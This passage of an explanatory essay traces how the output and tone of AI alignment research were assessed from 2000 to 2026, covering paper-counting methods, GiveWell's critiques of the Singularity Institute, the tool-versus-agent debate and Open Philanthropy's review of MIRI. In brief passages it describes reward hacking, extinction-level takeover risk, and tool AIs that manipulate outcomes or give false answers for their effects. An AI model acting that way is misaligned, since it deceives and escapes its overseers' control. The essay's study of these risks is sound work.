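# How the productivity and tone of AI alignment research have been assessed, 2000 to 2026

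## What is being judged, and how research output can be measured

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, especially systems more capable than people. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI, and each study draws that field's boundary differently. Many of alignment's founders held that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future, which they called an existential risk. Since about 2010, funders, critics, bibliometricians (who study research through data on publications, authors and citations) and the researchers themselves have tried to judge how much alignment research is produced, whether any of it brings a solution closer, and whether its warnings are credible.

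People in the field often summarize their view of the danger as one number, p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that no scientific method can determine the odds. Similar figures can also reflect very different views. One person may give a low figure because they think today's language models will never lead to general intelligence, another because they expect superintelligence soon but think it will be easy to align. The online essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that people misunderstand each other when they do not specify which question they are answering.

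### Where the field began and what it has called itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the problem for years when few others did. It was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent its early years mostly explaining and publicising the danger. It took its present name in 2013, when it turned to technical research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's founding arguments to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started, and among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* translated these concerns into tasks that machine learning researchers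 could take up. One was preventing reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, later hired their own alignment teams.

The field has changed its name several times, usually because outsiders had started using the old one. MIRI first wrote of "Friendly AI". Around 2015 researchers adopted "AI safety". *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute, interprets this as an attempt to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. The attempt partly succeeded, but it also meant that a researcher could work on "AI safety" with no interest in extinction. Some people therefore began to write "existential safety", which Burden et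 al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction.

The origin of the term "AI alignment" is better documented. A LessWrong discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, traces it from "the value alignment problem", a phrase in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to MIRI and then to the researcher Paul Christiano. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, adopted the word in its name in July 2018, and OpenAI and DeepMind also use it. People who use the term still disagree about its scope. Some apply it only to a system's motives, so an aligned assistant can still make an honest mistake, while others want it to cover the results as well.

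*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) uses the label "AI doomer" but concedes that it came from outside the group it describes. TechTarget reports that "AI doomerism" is more often an insult than a self-description. Speakers also use the term differently. One may call anyone a doomer who puts the chance of catastrophe above 80%, while another means anyone who shares a cluster of views associated with MIRI. People who object to the word say that it treats a belief, which evidence might change, as membership in a tribe. Those who keep using it reply that the group has abandoned one name after another and left its critics no accepted alternative.

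### The charge, taken apart

For most of the field's history, critics have said that its warnings of catastrophe grew faster than the technical work behind them. This accusation combines three claims: the tone darkened, the technical work lagged, and the evidence did not justify the darker tone.

The fairest way to test whether the tone darkened is to compare what the same people or institutions said at different dates. Comparing the typical researcher of 2010 with the most quoted one of 2023 would mostly measure how journalists choose whom to quote.

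Critics who claim that technical work lagged need to specify what it lagged behind, but they do not always do so. The usual comparison is with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. But alignment research might grow faster than capabilities research for a decade and still fall behind the difficulty of alignment, if each new generation of systems is harder to align than the last.

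Even if both claims are true, they do not show that the alarm was unjustified, because slow progress can itself be a reason for alarm. Suppose that in 2015 someone expects very powerful AI in thirty years and thinks alignment needs twenty years of work. By 2023 the same person expects it in ten years and thinks alignment still needs eighteen. Their tone has darkened and the technical work has lagged, but they have reasoned properly from their beliefs. To show that the alarm was unjustified, a critic has to challenge those beliefs or show that the person's estimates of danger rose when nothing relevant had happened. Slow progress also cannot by itself prove that the warnings were right, because a lag matters only if the danger is real.

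### Output, progress and relevance

"Technical work" is also ambiguous. It can mean output (papers, posts, results, researchers), which anyone can count after deciding what to include, or progress, which is how much closer that output brings the alignment problem to a solution. Progress on a research programme's own questions reduces the risk only if those questions are relevant to it.

Research can be technically impressive even when its value for reducing AI risk is doubtful, as a 2016 review shows. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, examined five results that MIRI considered among its best. One was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a computer system might reason reliably about computations similar to its own. Its reviewer called it technically impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done. The paper belonged to agent foundations,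 MIRI's programme of mathematical research on idealised reasoning agents. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers generally doubted that solving the programme's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed that doing so was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

The same paper was rated high on technical quality and low on relevance, and in a count of output it is one paper. The low relevance rating depended partly on a forecast of how AI would develop, which checking the proofs could not have settled. Open Philanthropy called this part of its judgement particularly tentative and said it had trouble finding people clearly qualified to make it.

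### Counting the papers

Output is the easiest of these to measure, though it is still not easy. The simplest method is a keyword search. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) first counted a paper on generative AI as safety research if its title or abstract contained any of 23 terms, including "risk", "control" and "evaluation". Papers of every kind report evaluations, and further sorting removed about two-thirds of the set, leaving 1,178 papers. More specific terms help. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for AI ethics, the neighbouring field concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They searched a collection of 102,329 conference papers and had a language model judge each match, which left 6,442 papers.

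Even a carefully chosen list of search terms can pick up unrelated papers. Silva (2026) points out in *Whose Safety?* that "alignment" can also mean image registration, the matching up of two pictures, and that "bias" can be statistical or social. Trends are harder still to measure because the field has changed names. A search for "AI alignment" will find very little from before 2014, however much people had written about Friendly AI.

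The alternative is to have someone who knows the field compile a list by hand. An annual literature review on LessWrong has done this since 2016, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Few irrelevant papers get in, because a person has looked at each one, but the compiler can easily miss work by people they have never heard of. A hand-built list can also include blog posts and reports, which matter a great deal in a field that developed on a forum. The 2026 conference survey *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* leaves them out and acknowledges that a large part of safety research appears in such places.

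Most recent counts use a classifier, a program that sorts each paper into a category, usually from its title and abstract. *Identifying AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a model trained on expert labels did much better than the alternatives at the related task of finding AI papers of all kinds. But somebody still has to choose the definition a classifier applies. Silva chose a narrow one, covering work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the robustness of ordinary models in a separate class. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) chose a broader one. Its *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as whatever helps AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects", which includes work on explainability and undesired bias. Using that definition, ETO's *The state of global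 AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. That figure is not a count of work on preventing extinction, and ETO warns readers with narrower concerns that its numbers may describe a different body of research.

Relevance is hard to judge whichever definition is used. The 2026 conference survey would ideally have scored each paper for its bearing on existential risk, but it found that language models judge this poorly and that human judgements sometimes conflict.

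### Why a good classifier can give a bad count

Because safety papers are rare, a classifier with a small error rate can still greatly overcount them. For example, if 100 of 10,000 papers are about safety, a classifier might find 90 of them and wrongly flag 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 papers. It would then report 288 safety papers, nearly three times the true number, and fewer than a third of those would be about safety. It would still have sorted almost 98% of all the papers correctly.

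Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the damage. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, give the standard correction:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the proportion of real safety papers that the classifier finds, here 0.90, and the false positive rate is the proportion of other papers that it wrongly flags, here 0.02. The reported share is 288 in 10,000, or 0.0288. The formula gives 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, which is 1%, or 100 papers. In practice, researchers estimate the error rates from a hand-labelled sample, and for a rare topic the corrected total is very sensitive to those estimates. An estimated false positive rate of 0.015 would give a corrected total of 156 papers, while 0.025 would give 43.

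Silva classified papers in two stages to guard against false positives. The first stage tended to keep doubtful papers, and the second was a closer check that removed nearly a third of those first marked as safety. Silva also ran a second language model on samples of the papers and had a person label the cases where the two models disagreed. The person agreed with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases.

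Errors of this sort distort trends as well as totals. The table applies the same classifier to three imaginary years.

| Year | All papers | Truly about safety | Correctly found | Wrongly flagged | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| B | 10,000 | 400 | 360 | 192 | 552 |
| C | 20,000 | 100 | 90 | 398 | 488 |

Between years A and B the field quadruples, but the reported count less than doubles. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) explains the general effect in a study of news articles and party manifestos. When a classifier makes errors at the same rates in two groups, the difference between their reported shares shrinks by a fixed factor, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the example above that factor is 0.88, so a true rise of 3 percentage points appears as 2.64. The study also found that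 the standard correction can overshoot, inflating some differences up to 3.9-fold, because the classifier's error rates differed between groups. Counts of safety papers across years could have the same problem if authors start using safety vocabulary for work they would once have described differently.

Safety research does not change from A to C, but the conferences double in size. The number of false positives doubles with them, which raises the reported count by 69%.

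Even with a perfect classifier, researchers must choose whether to report a count or a share. In Silva's data, the number of safety papers at ten conferences grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, while their share of all accepted papers grew about 13-fold, because the conferences had almost tripled in size. Judging whether alignment is keeping pace with capabilities research requires the share, or something like it. The count is more useful for judging whether enough people are working on a particular problem, such as deceptive AI, because it doesn't depend on how many other papers the conferences accepted that year.

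## An institute known for its warnings is judged on its record, 2000 to 2012

The Singularity Institute published so few papers in its first decade that counting them reveals little about it. The people who assessed it between 2010 and 2012 looked instead at its arguments, its staff and what it had achieved. Most of them wanted to know whether it deserved donations.

### What the institute did

The institute's central idea was "Friendly AI". Its researchers expected someone to eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more capable than people in every relevant way, and expected it to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores possible states of the world. They thought the machine would remake the world in a way that wiped people out unless the formula closely matched human values. The institute therefore wanted to work out how to specify a safe utility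 function before anyone built the machine.

Its staff spent much of their time on other things. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, more than a million words of online essays on rationality, and the institute hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In early 2011 Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed several people there about their work. Yudkowsky was turning the essays into two books. Two colleagues were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals, and visiting fellows were working on how to model friendliness. The president was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet. All this cost about $500,000 a year. Over the previous year the institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

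Karnofsky told the institute's representatives that he saw few publications and little else he would call impressive. They replied that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had dropped a programming language called Flare after deciding that it solved the wrong problem. They were also reluctant to release anything that might help others build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. If they were withholding useful work, a count of publications would understate their work, but outsiders had no way to check. Karnofsky suggested that they demonstrate their ability in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation.

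### First judgements, 2010

GiveWell had already commented on the institute in mid-2010, in a short blog post titled *Singularity Summit* (2010). It called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments, Karnofsky added that most arguments for funding work on extinction risks would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people asking for money. He compared them to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large payoff that the victim cannot quite rule out. Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but in this case he had no figure to trust. The institute's staff later told him that they did not rely on the mugging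 argument, though others might make it on their behalf.

Without that argument, the institute had to show that catastrophe was reasonably likely, and Ben Goertzel doubted that it had. He was developing an open-source AGI system, OpenCog, which the institute had helped to fund in 2008, and he had once held the title of its director of research. In October 2010 Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, criticised the belief that anyone who built advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this belief, so he put one together himself from four premises:

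1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose all regard for people.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its designers have proved it Friendly, a system that goes through a hard takeoff will very probably not respect people's right to exist.

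Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they had changed many times already. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but expected AI to approach it gradually, with plenty of warning from systems obviously as intelligent as a clever person. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, partly because nobody could define "safe" precisely enough. He proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, and studying how they behaved before humanity decided together what to do next.

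AI companies have since followed the first half of this plan, but the second half, the collective decision, has not happened. The companies build systems and learn how safe they are mainly by testing them, and no leading company waits for a proof of safety.

### Karnofsky's objections to the argument

Karnofsky, who later oversaw grants to the institute at Open Philanthropy, published a much longer assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in May 2012. He declined to recommend the institute and argued that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating. He made three objections to the institute's argument.

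Karnofsky argued that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI, had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The argument might contain a mistake, the formal definition of safety might not capture what the designers meant, what they meant might itself be disastrous, or the machine might have a faulty model of the world. Cryptographers still make the first two kinds of mistake after decades of practice. His underlying worry was that complex plans usually fail without trial and error, and the institute proposed to switch on an all-powerful machine without any.

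Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, agreed that the problem was very hard and suggested more ways an attempt could fail. But he thought not trying would be worse, and that the objection therefore mattered only if there was a safer alternative. Karnofsky answered that safer approaches might exist that nobody had thought of yet. The objection remains untested, because nobody has built an AGI around a utility function believed to be proven safe. Companies now correct their systems by trial and error, as Karnofsky wanted, but the institute feared a system so powerful that its makers would get no second try.

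**Karnofsky argued that the institute had ignored the difference between tools and agents.** He said both kinds of program start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences, and lets them decide. Google Maps, for instance, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it does not drive the car. He thought that practically all software could run as a tool and that AGI probably could too. In his view, a tool would be much safer, and people could use it to help design a safe agent. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent.

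Karnofsky had worked out the idea the year before in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagreed mainly about what people would do with a powerful tool. Tallinn said a programmer could trivially turn it into an agent by adding a loop that keeps asking the tool what to do and then does it. He added that rival groups would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted that adding the loop would probably be easy, but he thought even a greedy owner would rather use the tool to gain power than let it act on its own. In *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he concluded that their differences had more to do with philosophy and with how people would use AI than with computer science.

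Yudkowsky replied to the published version in June 2012. He pointed out that much software already acted without asking, such as when computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He also argued that a powerful tool could be dangerous. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. If it scores its answers by their results, it may choose a false answer because of what people will do when they act on it. He concluded that judging whether a particular tool was safe would take the same expertise as designing a Friendly agent. He defended the institute's silence on the idea by saying that experts had proposed many different "obvious" solutions to AI risk, and that leading figures such as Marvin Minsky had not proposed this one. Gwern later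 added, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a system built only to answer questions might change the world to make its predictions easier.

Tallinn was right that people would turn tools into agents. The chatbots that became popular from 2022 were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they gave an answer and a person decided what to do with it. Companies then put the same kind of model inside loops that let it run code, use websites and carry out long tasks, because an assistant is more useful when it can do the work instead of just describing it. The commercial success of agents does not refute Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer, but it does mean that developers gave up whatever extra safety tools offered.

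**The institute's theory depended on too many things being true at once.** It would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before specialised AI had transformed the world or given researchers much better ways of studying the problem, and only if the theory applied to that kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. In his conversation with Tallinn, he had compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on that call. When Tallinn said that the world was trying to defuse a bomb, Amodei replied that the bomb might look nothing like what they imagined, so trying to defuse it could set it off.

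Muehlhauser answered that the case for worrying about AI did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research begun early could improve the odds. This is a good defence of the general concern, but Karnofsky was mainly criticising a particular theory. His criticism has been largely right so far, since developers train large neural networks on data and do not write a utility function in advance. But his 90% now looks too high, because a central question in alignment research is whether these networks have acquired the goals their developers intended.

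Karnofsky also thought a broad defence made the institute harder to fund. Donors can judge a group with a narrow task by its results, but if a group promises to do whatever will reduce the risk, they have to trust its people, and so need stronger evidence that those people are unusually capable.

### The institute's productivity

Karnofsky did not find that evidence. He thought the institute published little for the size of its staff, though he gave no figures, and spent most of its time on activities other than AI or theory. It had set few goals that it could clearly fail to meet. It also lacked impressive endorsements. Its best-known supporters, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific views and seemed to disagree with them. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, equal to 22% of that year's budget, though this reflects more on its management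 than on its research.

Muehlhauser accepted much of this. In a comment beneath the assessment, he wrote that before he joined in September 2011, the institute had very few peer-reviewed publications, no strategic plan and no list of the research problems it was working on. It had also not written up its main technical result, a theory of decision-making, in a form that most researchers in the field could follow. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. When a commenter suggested that the institute's improvements had depended on more funding, he replied that many of them came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits, and that the real obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality".

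He defended the institute's priorities by arguing that a proper research team would need exceptional mathematicians and at least a few million dollars a year. Until recently the institute had found neither, so it had concentrated on building a community that could supply both. A count of papers would not measure the value of that work, and the community later produced donors and researchers. But the institute, by its director's account, had spent its first decade warning about a technical problem and had published very little towards solving it.

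### The tone of the institute and its supporters

Karnofsky's main complaint about tone was that the institute and its supporters seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without good evidence. When others rejected their arguments, he wrote, they often blamed the critics' reasoning instead of re-examining their own. He thought the best evidence of superior rationality would be outstanding achievements. Muehlhauser replied that psychologists had found that rationality only weakly predicts success, but he admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* also finds "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writing, but counts it as part of his charm.

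Some supporters went much further. Goertzel wrote his criticism because people influenced by the institute had flooded an earlier post of his with comments, many of which expressed the hope that his project would fail before it killed everyone. One commenter compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel thought this person was probably not directly affiliated with the institute, so the remark is poor evidence of how its staff spoke. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a much more courteous exchange from January 2012, opened with a list of points on which the two agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course.

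The institute was also far more alarmed than mainstream AI researchers. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, quotes a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which suggested informing the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Tallinn, by contrast, put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. But the institute's founder, Yudkowsky, was more hopeful about a carefully designed Friendly AI than its best-known critic, Karnofsky. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that doom was guaranteed if people built a self-modifying AI without any proofs about how it would behave. He thought that with such proofs it might work, and he asked how Karnofsky could know that a carefully checked design would fail more than 90% of the time. If humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and could recover from wrong guesses,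 he wrote, he would be pretty relaxed about the outcome.

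## Experts review the theory and mainstream researchers react, 2013 to 2019

Technical research became the institute's main work in 2013, when it renamed itself MIRI. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, more than three times its annual budget in early 2011. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that most of its researchers were fairly recent hires. Nate Soares, by then its executive director, counted ten papers on its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The complaint that MIRI published almost nothing no longer applied, so critics could instead ask whether the papers were any good and whether solving the problems in them would make AI safer.

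### What agent foundations asks

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* sets out three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues a given set of objectives, making it tolerant of its designers' mistakes, and choosing the right objectives. MIRI worked mostly on the first, which seemed to offer the most questions researchers could already tackle.

Soares explains in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI's researchers found these questions by imagining designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for obstacles they could not overcome even in principle. They did not usually start by picturing a disaster and work backwards.

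One obstacle was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out but has not had time to. For example, someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow that answer, because it in effect assumes that reasoners have already done all possible mathematics. Under the theory, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfect reasoner must be equally sure of both.

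Real machines have limited time, so they face this problem whenever they try to predict what a complicated program will do, including a modified version of themselves. Soares studied logic because it already had good tools for describing claims about programs, though he did not expect advanced AI to work by proving theorems. He hoped a theory of reasoning with limited time would help designers understand how an AI reaches its conclusions, much as probability theory helps them understand how systems learn from data.

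### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial solution. It treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share, which is the probability it assigns to the statement, so 10 cents means 10%. A separate program slowly proves theorems. The prices are acceptable if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

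This one condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 40 cents and its opposite at 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of collecting $1, without knowing which is true or even what the statement means. Or suppose the reasoner keeps pricing claims that some distant digit of π is a 7 at 15 cents. A trader can sell those shares and gain an average of about 5 cents on each, because only one in ten pays out. The reasoner can stop such traders only by correcting its prices.

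Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that a computer program can meet the condition. On day *n* their algorithm pools the possible traders, limits each one's budget and gives less weight to those further down its list. It then searches for prices at which the pool cannot gain more than 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The pool's total gain therefore stays below

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

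If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the pool would make them too, so no trader can.

The method can also handle statements about its own prices, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". Traders want to buy if the price is lower than that, because the statement is then true, and to sell if it is higher, because the statement is then false. To keep the price from flipping endlessly, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, which guarantees that some price will settle the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, adds that a reasoner using this method comes to place strong trust in its own reasoning.

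The algorithm has no direct practical use. It is extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to work on a particular question. Its probabilities eventually become reliable, but no program can calculate in general how long that will take. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged these limits and compared the algorithm with earlier theories of ideal prediction, which are also unusable as they stand but have influenced practical methods. Logical induction was progress on a question that philosophers and mathematicians had discussed since at least 1950, but whether it was progress on alignment depended on how the theory would eventually apply to real AI systems.

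### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy tried to answer both questions when it considered a grant to MIRI. It examined five results from the previous 18 months. Its technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four written papers. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and why it might matter. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their views.

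The external reviewers assessed the papers' quality, novelty and difficulty, while the advisers focused on their value for AI safety. Before the reviews began, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions. The table shows the probability he assigned to an external reviewer calling each paper "good" rather than "meh" or "bad".

| Result | Subject | External reviews | Predicted chance of "good" | Reception |
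|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | Programs that reason about similar programs | 1 | 10% | Technically impressive |
| Optimal Predictors (draft) | Estimating answers that are too costly to compute | 2 | 25% | Very mixed |
| Inductive Coherence | Probabilities that respect logical relationships | 2 | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence | Learning patterns when answers arrive late | 2 | 8% | Unimpressed |
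| Logical induction | Doing the last two jobs together | 0 | No figure | Internal reviews only |

Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce as much in one to three years, and that a supervised student would be much more productive.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) show how widely the papers differed. The external reviewer who admired Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two".

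The objections to *Inductive Coherence* were more about its usefulness. One external reviewer saw no reason to think the properties it guaranteed were the right ones, and pointed out that its algorithm was hopelessly slow. An adviser added that the guarantees were about a system's eventual conclusions, so a system could satisfy them and still be certain today of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. For safety, the adviser wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now.

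### How far to trust the verdict

The graduate-student comparison does not measure MIRI's total productivity, because Open Philanthropy asked for a sample that favoured newer staff. It wanted to know what additional hires might contribute, and to avoid older work that might have involved Christiano, one of its own advisers. Both reasons were sensible for a funder, but the resulting sample is a poor guide to the institute's best work.

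The choice of papers also hurt MIRI. Soares had thought of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result, because he was interested in how the simplest methods for their two tasks did not fit together. He agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling alone. Combining the two approaches led to logical induction, which MIRI considered much more important. No external expert reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. MIRI had also submitted a paper on a long-standing problem in game theory. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" external review, higher than for any paper in the table, but Open Philanthropy did not include it.

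The reviewers also disagreed about difficulty. The other external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write up a correct proof. This reviewer had found gaps in the main proof, and MIRI then published clarifications. The estimates ranged from a day or two for a student to a month or two for a junior professor, too wide a range to support a precise measure of output.

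The same reviewer asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. This exchange gives some support to MIRI's complaint that experts from neighbouring fields could miss the point of its work.

MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was true, poor reviews were weak evidence. Soares's numbers show how weak. He believed the work was valuable, yet he gave *Asymptotic Convergence* a 92% chance of a "bad" or "meh" review and *Inductive Coherence* an 80% chance. Suppose worthless papers always get such reviews, valuable ones get them at the rates he predicted, and the four external reviews of these papers were independent. The reviews would then multiply the odds that the work was worthless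 by

(1 ÷ 0.92)² × (1 ÷ 0.80)² ≈ 1.85.

Someone who began with a 50% belief that the work was valuable would still give it about 35%.

But this calculation relies on Soares's estimate of how experts receive good work. Someone who expects valuable research to impress half its reviewers would draw a far stronger conclusion from four poor reviews. Soares also gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good review, and it got one. So outsiders could recognise at least one kind of achievement in MIRI's work without long conversations with its staff.

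Yudkowsky, in comments that MIRI shared before the review, questioned whether technical difficulty was worth measuring. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He thought a difficult proof was often a sign that researchers were still confused. His objection is fair, since many important ideas do look obvious afterwards. But if good ideas are expected to look simple, failure is hard to recognise, because useless ideas can look simple too. If MIRI's work was not to be judged by whether it impressed experts, it needed another test, such as whether researchers elsewhere used its results to build safer systems.

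Soares thought he disagreed with Open Philanthropy's advisers mainly about AI rather than about the papers. He accepted that early superhuman systems would probably arrive before anyone had a principled understanding of how they reasoned, but he thought aligning them in those circumstances would be much harder than the advisers did. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. As MIRI (2016) pointed out when it announced the grant, all four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which took a different approach based on modern machine learning. They were not neutral about which approach was most promising, though this does not mean that they judged MIRI unfairly.

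### Dewey's doubts

Dewey explained his view more fully in 2017. He agreed with much of MIRI's reasoning, including that advanced AI would have a huge impact, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they could not explain why a system would be aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would provide that explanation.

Dewey's first reason was that the theory probably would not describe the systems people built. MIRI wanted complete, principled accounts of good reasoning, but he knew of no case in which researchers had used such an account to find or fix a problem in a real AI system. A neural network might in theory approximate some ideal reasoner, but describing it that way might not help anyone predict how it would fail.

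Dewey also thought that more AI researchers would support the work if it were very promising. Soares blamed much of the gap on poor communication, including his own, but Dewey noted that the reviewers had generally described the papers and their purpose accurately. Dewey's argument about support was weakened by his own view that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up. He blamed social barriers and poor communication in that case, but was less willing to do so for the AI research because he had no comparable group of experts who had studied it closely and admired it.

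Dewey's third reason was that he saw a better alternative, which he called learning to reason from humans. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved, and to check with them when it was unsure. The system could then do something terrible only through a series of steps that people would endorse. Its understanding of human values could be imperfect, since even a vague one should include the fact that people do not want to be killed. Dewey was about 75% confident that this approach was more promising than MIRI's research, though he acknowledged that little work had been done on it and that it might not scale to systems much more powerful than people.

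He estimated about a 20% chance that mature research of MIRI's kind would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He reduced this to about 10% after allowing for the alternatives. He still wanted to fund some of it, because few others would and because MIRI's researchers had been early to see the problem.

Soares replied that basic mistakes early in a design could be very hard to correct later. His example was an early 1970s decision about how the programming language C should mark the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He expected general understanding to help with many kinds of failure, so he did not think each research problem had to match a particular disaster.

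Dewey has been largely right about which methods developers would use. AI companies train large neural networks partly on human demonstrations and ratings, and agent foundations has had little visible influence on that training. MIRI's deeper worry was whether such methods would be enough for systems that people can no longer supervise, and current practice does not settle that. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, still called MIRI's programme one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

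### Why the funding grew

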